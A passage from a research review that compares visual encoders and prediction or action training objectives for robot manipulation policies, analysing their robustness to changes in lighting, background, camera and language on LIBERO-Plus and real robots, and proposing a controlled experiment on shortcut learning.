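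| Encoder | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Light | Background | Noise | Camera | Robot | Layout | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 94.9 | 67.0 | 95.0 | 87.6 | 63.0 | 39.0 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 54.2 |
| DINOv3, large | 93.4 | 64.3 | 94.8 | 82.8 | 73.4 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 71.8 | 49.8 |
| Wan2.2 image compressor | 92.6 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 10.1 | 56.5 | 35.8 | 57.3 | 73.4 | 45.4 |
| InternVideo3 | 93.1 | 68.6 | 88.4 | 90.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 | 43.8 |
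| V-JEPA 2, large | 96.9 | 74.2 | 96.6 | 89.8 | 69.7 | 52.9 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 59.5 |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 97.9 | 76.1 | 97.4 | 89.0 | 80.1 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 59.1 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, large | 97.3 | 79.3 | 97.2 | 80.0 | 87.8 | 70.0 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 64.9 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, giant | 97.7 | 78.4 | 96.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 61.8 | 78.5 | 80.7 | 60.0 |

The large V-JEPA 2.1 encoder scored 79.3 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, 12.2 points above DINOv2. When each axis is weighted by its number of tasks, the 31.0-point gap on the camera axis accounts for 4.9 points of this lead, and sensor noise accounts for another 4.0. Changed light adds only 0.2 points. DINOv2 did better on the background axis, which reduces the lead by 0.8 points.

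On the two axes that alter only appearance, the best encoder overall therefore had no advantage over one trained on still images. The other three V-JEPA encoders scored 89 or 90 per cent on backgrounds, so the low score of 80.0 may be specific to one model or one training run. But even those three beat DINOv2 by at most about two points.

The large gap on the appearance axes is between the image compressor of the Wan2.2 video generator and both DINOv2 and V-JEPA. With the compressor's features, the policy completed only 10.1 per cent of the tasks with new backgrounds. DINOv2 and V-JEPA both avoided this failure, although only V-JEPA learned from video. This is good evidence that learned features work better than compressed pixels, but little evidence that a policy needs features trained on movement.

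Changing the encoder in this comparison also changes both the policy's input and the predictor's target, so either could cause the difference. V-JEPA combines two frames in each feature vector, while DINOv2 processes frames one by one, so the V-JEPA policies probably had more information about movement. That information may not have mattered much. When Clémente and colleagues encoded every frame as a still image in their own V-JEPA policy, success on RoboTwin changed by at most 1.1 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

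### What the prediction loss adds

Removing the loss for predicting future features, with the encoder and network unchanged, lowered V-JEPA Policy's LIBERO-Plus score from 79.3 to 68.8 per cent. That is close to the 67.0 per cent DINOv2 reached with the loss, so much of V-JEPA's lead depends on training the policy to predict. The policy's success in familiar scenes also fell, from 97.3 to 91.7 per cent. *JEPA Dots* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) attached the same frozen encoder to a much smaller action network without a prediction loss, which completed only 69.9 per cent of the ordinary LIBERO tasks.

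*PINT* (2026), which describes a policy that contains a video generator, breaks down a similar test by type of change. Removing future-video supervision from the first training stage lowered LIBERO-Plus success by 4.3 points overall, by 5.3 under changed lighting, and by 8.4 when the robot started in a new pose. Prediction therefore helped with lighting, but its benefit was not specific to appearance. The connection between the generator and the rest of the policy mattered far more. Replacing the learned signal that guides the generator with ordinary prompts lowered success with new backgrounds by 45.7 points, but LIBERO success by only 2.1.

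### Pretraining the predictor on more videos

Zhang and colleagues also pretrained V-JEPA Policy's predictor on videos and instructions from the varied robot dataset DROID, without using the recorded actions. They then trained the whole policy on LIBERO as before, and its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 79.3 to 91.5 per cent. Without the DROID pretraining, training for almost three times as many updates on LIBERO raised the score only to 81.6 per cent.

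| Predictor | Light | Background | Noise | Camera | Robot | Layout | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on LIBERO only | 97.2 | 80.0 | 87.8 | 70.0 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 64.9 |
| Pretrained on DROID | 97.4 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 87.9 | 94.6 |

The gain of 15.8 points on backgrounds is the best result for prediction on an appearance axis, but the largest gain was on the language axis, and the two gains may be connected. Clémente and colleagues found stray text in the benchmark's instructions. The number of affected tasks exactly matches the number outside the language axis, which suggests that the background tasks contain the text. Zhang and colleagues report 51.5 per cent for Fast-WAM, which is its score with the stray text, so their own tests probably contained it too. A predictor that had learned from DROID's instructions might ignore stray text such as "light 1" at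 the end of a sentence. If so, part of the improvement on backgrounds comes from better handling of language.

The longer LIBERO run does not isolate the effect of the objective either. Pretraining used 100,000 updates with 192 clips each, or 19.2 million clips, while the longer run used 7.7 million in total. DROID also shows many more rooms and objects than LIBERO. The experiment shows that more varied video, even without action labels, can help a policy. To show that predicting features caused the improvement, researchers would have to train the same predictor on the same videos with another target.

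On a real two-armed robot, pretraining raised success from 11 to 15 of 20 trials on one task and from 7 to 17 on another. Zhang and colleagues kept the lighting constant in these trials, so the results measure skill in familiar conditions.

### Image features as prediction targets

*Ego Guidance* (2026) separates the prediction target from the policy's input. Its policy, SPAR, starts from a vision-language model and always receives images through that model's frozen encoder. During training, an extra network predicts the features of one frame about half a second ahead, using the same internal states as the action network. The researchers discard the extra network before the robot acts, so the target can influence the policy only by changing the weights of the shared language model.

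SPAR was trained on robot data and first-person human videos with six targets, and each result was averaged over three runs. SigLIP 2 features gave the highest average on LIBERO-Plus (76.2 per cent), followed by features from the policy's own encoder (75.6) and DINOv2 (74.9). The Wan2.2 compressor again came last, with 60.0. Features from the policy's own encoder worked best under changed lighting and backgrounds, and DINOv2 features worked best under sensor noise. The three leading targets all come from encoders that process single images.

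V-JEPA 2 was among the six targets, and its average fell between those of DINOv2 and the Wan2.2 compressor. But its encoder expects pairs of frames, and the researchers filled each pair by repeating one frame, so the target contained no motion. The result does not contradict V-JEPA's lead in V-JEPA Policy, where V-JEPA also supplied the input and received real pairs. In a separate experiment with SigLIP 2 features, predicting four future frames instead of one raised success by only 0.3 points. A policy can evidently benefit from predicting features even when the target contains very little information about motion.

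The same objective could help or hurt, depending on the training videos. Adding unfiltered clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, made SPAR perform worse than training on robot data alone. The human videos helped once the researchers kept only clips with little camera motion and visible hands, about a quarter of the total. With another video collection, increasing the amount from 0 to 1,500 hours steadily raised success on LIBERO-Plus but hardly changed it on LIBERO.

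The researchers then compared SPAR with π0.5 on a real robot that had to move a cucumber or hand over a flower. They lit the scene with a dim white lamp and a flickering coloured one, covered the tabletop with a checked cloth, or added similar objects. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials.

| Task and policy | Original scene | Light | Tablecloth | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
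| Cucumber, SPAR | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Cucumber, π0.5 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Flower, SPAR | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flower, π0.5 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

*Ego Guidance* cites the cucumber results as a sign of lower sensitivity to appearance. Across both tasks, however, each policy succeeded in 21 of the 40 trials with changed light or a new tablecloth. The two policies also learned from different robot data, and the researchers did not include a version of SPAR without future prediction in the robot tests.

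### Training on actions

Two of the studies use action as the target. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) present an encoder called CAIP in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*. They started from SigLIP 2 and trained on about 32,000 hours of first-person video, with 88 hours of robot data. They estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand in each video. CAIP learns to match an image and its instruction to the hand movements of the next two seconds, and to distinguish those movements from the ones in other clips.

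This is an action objective, but the encoder has to forecast the movement from a single image, so the recolouring argument for optical flow does not apply. The form of the loss also mattered, since an encoder trained to output the hand movements directly did not learn useful features.

With a frozen CAIP encoder, a two-armed robot averaged 76.0 per cent success over six tasks, compared with 43.4 per cent for SigLIP 2 in the same policy. For three of the tasks, Sharma and colleagues also changed the lighting or added two distracting objects. The table shows average success in per cent.

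| Frozen encoder | Original scene | Extra lamp | Dimmed light | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81.3 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3.5 vision encoder | 36.1 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| MVP | 52.1 | 5.6 | 17.4 | 9.7 |

CAIP had the highest success rate in every condition, but it kept 53 per cent of its original success in dimmed light and 65 per cent among distractors, while the Qwen encoder kept 67 and 79 per cent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the Qwen policy started from a lower success rate. MVP's collapse matches its poor robustness in Burns and colleagues' study. The tests did not include SigLIP 2. CAIP started from SigLIP 2's weights, so comparing the two was the most likely way to show whether training on actions had changed the encoder's sensitivity to light.

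Task-Agnostic Pretraining (TAP), by contrast, uses inverse dynamics, so the model receives the images from before and after the action. *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this forces the encoder to attend to what changes and ignore lighting, textures and clutter. As with optical flow, the loss allows the encoder to ignore them but does not force it to.

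TAP learns first from robot recordings without instructions, then from a smaller set of demonstrations with instructions. In Simpler, it scored 10 percentage points higher than ordinary behaviour cloning with the same architecture. But the behaviour-cloning policy learned only from the demonstrations, while TAP also learned from 20,000 other trajectories, so the extra robot data could explain the gain regardless of the training target.

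For the real robot, the extra recordings were 30 hours of random movement. Random movement also addresses the data problem, because it does not link particular scenes to reaching for particular objects. After a change of camera position, TAP succeeded in 25 per cent of trials, while policies pretrained on much larger datasets failed every time. A camera move changes geometry, so this result does not show that TAP ignores texture or light. The random movements also came from the robot's own workspace, which the larger datasets did not cover.

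### Predicting masks instead of pixels

*Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trains a video model to predict images that leave out most of appearance. To make these images, Lou and colleagues labelled the robot and the relevant objects in every training frame and gave each its own flat colour. The model learns to predict these images from four ordinary frames and the instruction. Lou and colleagues then train the model and an action network together on the action loss alone. At test time the policy receives ordinary camera images and needs no masks.

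Masks show where objects are and how their outlines move, so they are the closest of the five targets to motion. Unlike optical flow, they also encode a human choice about which objects matter. A policy trained with masks as its target benefits from some of the same information as a policy trained on repainted images.

Lou and colleagues trained policies on 50 demonstrations of each of four real tasks, then changed the tablecloth, the brightness or the colour of the objects. The table gives each success rate as a percentage of 80 trials. GE-ACT is a policy that predicts ordinary video frames.

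| Policy | Original scene | Background | Light | Object colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask World Model | 67.5 | 27.5 | 56.3 | 42.5 |
| π0 | 38.8 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 26.3 |
| GE-ACT | 23.8 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 15.0 |

Averaged over the three changes, Mask World Model succeeded 42.1 per cent of the time and π0 19.2 per cent. π0 kept 49 per cent of the success rate it had before the changes. If Mask World Model had kept the same share, it would still have succeeded about 33 per cent of the time. On this calculation, 14 of the 23 percentage points between them come from Mask World Model's higher success rate before the changes, and 9 from keeping a larger share of it.

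The advantage in retention also depends on what changes in the scene. Mask World Model kept 83 per cent of its success under new lighting, against 45 per cent for π0, but π0 kept slightly more when the objects changed colour. GE-ACT, which predicts pixels, the target that masks are meant to improve on, kept 79 per cent under new lighting and as large a share as Mask World Model under new object colours. It did much worse than Mask World Model only when the background changed.

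Lou and colleagues ran two comparisons in simulation that come closer to isolating the effect of the prediction target, because they used the same training data and recipe for predicting masks and for predicting ordinary frames. In one design, predicting masks raised average LIBERO success from 67.5 to 81.0 per cent. In the other, the paper's text reports an improvement from 87.3 to 91.8 per cent, but its results table gives 91.9 for ordinary frames, which would mean no improvement. Neither comparison included changes in appearance.

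### Other explanations for the gains

The five studies differ in more than their objectives.

| Study | Target | Kind of objective | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | features of future frames | prediction | each encoder's own training data; two frames per vector in V-JEPA |
| *Ego Guidance* | features of one future frame | prediction | training data behind each target; numbers per feature vector |
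| Sharma and colleagues | hand movements after an image | action | 32,000 hours of additional video |
| Shi and colleagues | action between two images | action | additional robot recordings |
| Lou and colleagues | future object masks | prediction | labels that mark the relevant objects |

Other design choices can affect robustness more than these objectives. In the policy of Clémente and colleagues, removing image augmentation lowered LIBERO-Plus success almost three times as much as removing future prediction. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) changes the starting point from which a policy generates its output. This raises the LIBERO-Plus score of π0.5 from 80.7 to 84.5 per cent and that of ImageWAM, a policy built on an image generator, from 82.5 to 88.6 per cent, without a new way of training the visual encoder. Model size has a less consistent effect. The giant V-JEPA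 2.1 scored slightly below the large one on LIBERO-Plus, whereas CAIP gained more than 30 points on three tasks when its encoder grew from the base to the large size.

General skill is harder to separate from robustness. A better policy usually succeeds more often everywhere, and near 100 per cent there is little room for its advantage to show. Zhang and colleagues stress that V-JEPA's lead over DINOv2 grows from 2.4 points on LIBERO to 12.2 on LIBERO-Plus. Odds offer another way to compare policies across easy and hard conditions. If two policies succeed with probabilities $s_1$ and $s_2$, the ratio of their odds is

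$$\frac{s_1/(1-s_1)}{s_2/(1-s_2)}.$$

Measured by the ratio of their odds of success, V-JEPA has the same advantage over DINOv2 on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. On LIBERO, V-JEPA's odds are 35.4 (97.25 to 2.75) and DINOv2's are 18.6 (94.9 to 5.1), a ratio of 1.9. On LIBERO-Plus, the odds are 3.8 and 2.0, and the ratio is again 1.9.

| Comparison | Ratio in original scenes | Ratio in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
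| V-JEPA 2.1 against DINOv2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| V-JEPA Policy with against without its prediction loss | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Predictor pretrained on DROID against LIBERO only | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| DINOv2 against the Wan2.2 compressor | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Mask World Model against π0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| CAIP against the Qwen encoder, extra lamp | 7.7 | 3.7 |

The advantage grows under shift in only two comparisons, pretraining on DROID and using DINOv2's features instead of compressed pixels. In the DINOv2 comparison, the ratio on the background axis alone is about 63, far too large for general skill to explain. The other gains look like improvements in general skill. Odds are only one possible scale, and the last row rests on 36 trials per condition, so the table cannot rule out an effect on robustness, but it does show that a widening gap in percentage points is weak evidence for one.

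### A test that varies only the target

None of the five studies used training demonstrations in which appearance identified the task, so they could not measure shortcut learning. In the experiment described earlier, Kim, Kim and colleagues used demonstrations in which the camera view identified the task, and found that predicting ordinary video features barely reduced the shortcut. They did not test pixels, flow or tracks as prediction targets.

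A decisive test would train one encoder architecture on one set of videos, separately for each of four targets: pixels, features, optical flow and point tracks. Every encoder would start from the same weights, receive two frames, and train with the same augmentation for the same number of updates. A simulator could supply exact flow and tracks, with camera motion removed. Researchers would have to train the network that supplies the feature targets on the same videos, because DINOv2 or V-JEPA would bring in knowledge from other data.

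They would then freeze each encoder and train policies on two equally large sets of demonstrations. In the correlated set, the robot always picks up the mug on a striped cloth and the bowl on a plain one, with both objects present each time. In the balanced set, each task appears equally often on each cloth. The test reverses the correlation by instructing the robot to pick up the mug on the plain cloth or the bowl on the striped one.

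For an encoder trained on target $o$, let $S_o$ be the success rate in these reversed trials. The cost of the correlation is

$$G_o = S_o^{\text{balanced}} - S_o^{\text{correlated}}.$$

Suppose the pixel encoder scores 80 per cent after balanced training and 20 per cent after correlated training, and the flow encoder scores 90 and 30. The flow encoder is 10 points better in both cases, but both policies lose 60 points when trained on correlated data, so flow has improved skill without reducing reliance on the shortcut. If the flow encoder instead scored 80 and 50, the drop would be halved. To confirm that the failures come from the shortcut, researchers could use a fixed rule like that of Gerigk and colleagues to count how often the robot reaches for the object that was paired with the cloth in training.

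The test would need many trials. Comparing two such drops in success rate involves four success rates, so with $n$ trials per rate, the standard error of the difference between the drops can be as large as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 400 trials per rate, that is 5 percentage points. Trials of a single trained policy also don't capture the variation between training runs, so each combination needs several runs. Five runs of each of the eight combinations would mean training 40 policies, which is feasible in simulation.

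A few additions to the experiment would show why an objective helped. Testing with a third, unfamiliar cloth would measure sensitivity to new appearance separately from the shortcut. Repeating the experiment with the camera view as the cue would test the reasoning behind motion objectives. Flow and tracks depend on the viewpoint, so these objectives should give less protection in that case. Fine-tuning the encoders would show whether any benefit remains after behaviour cloning. The robot should also have one task that requires colour, such as responding to a red or green stove light, because an encoder that passed the other tests by discarding colour would fail it.
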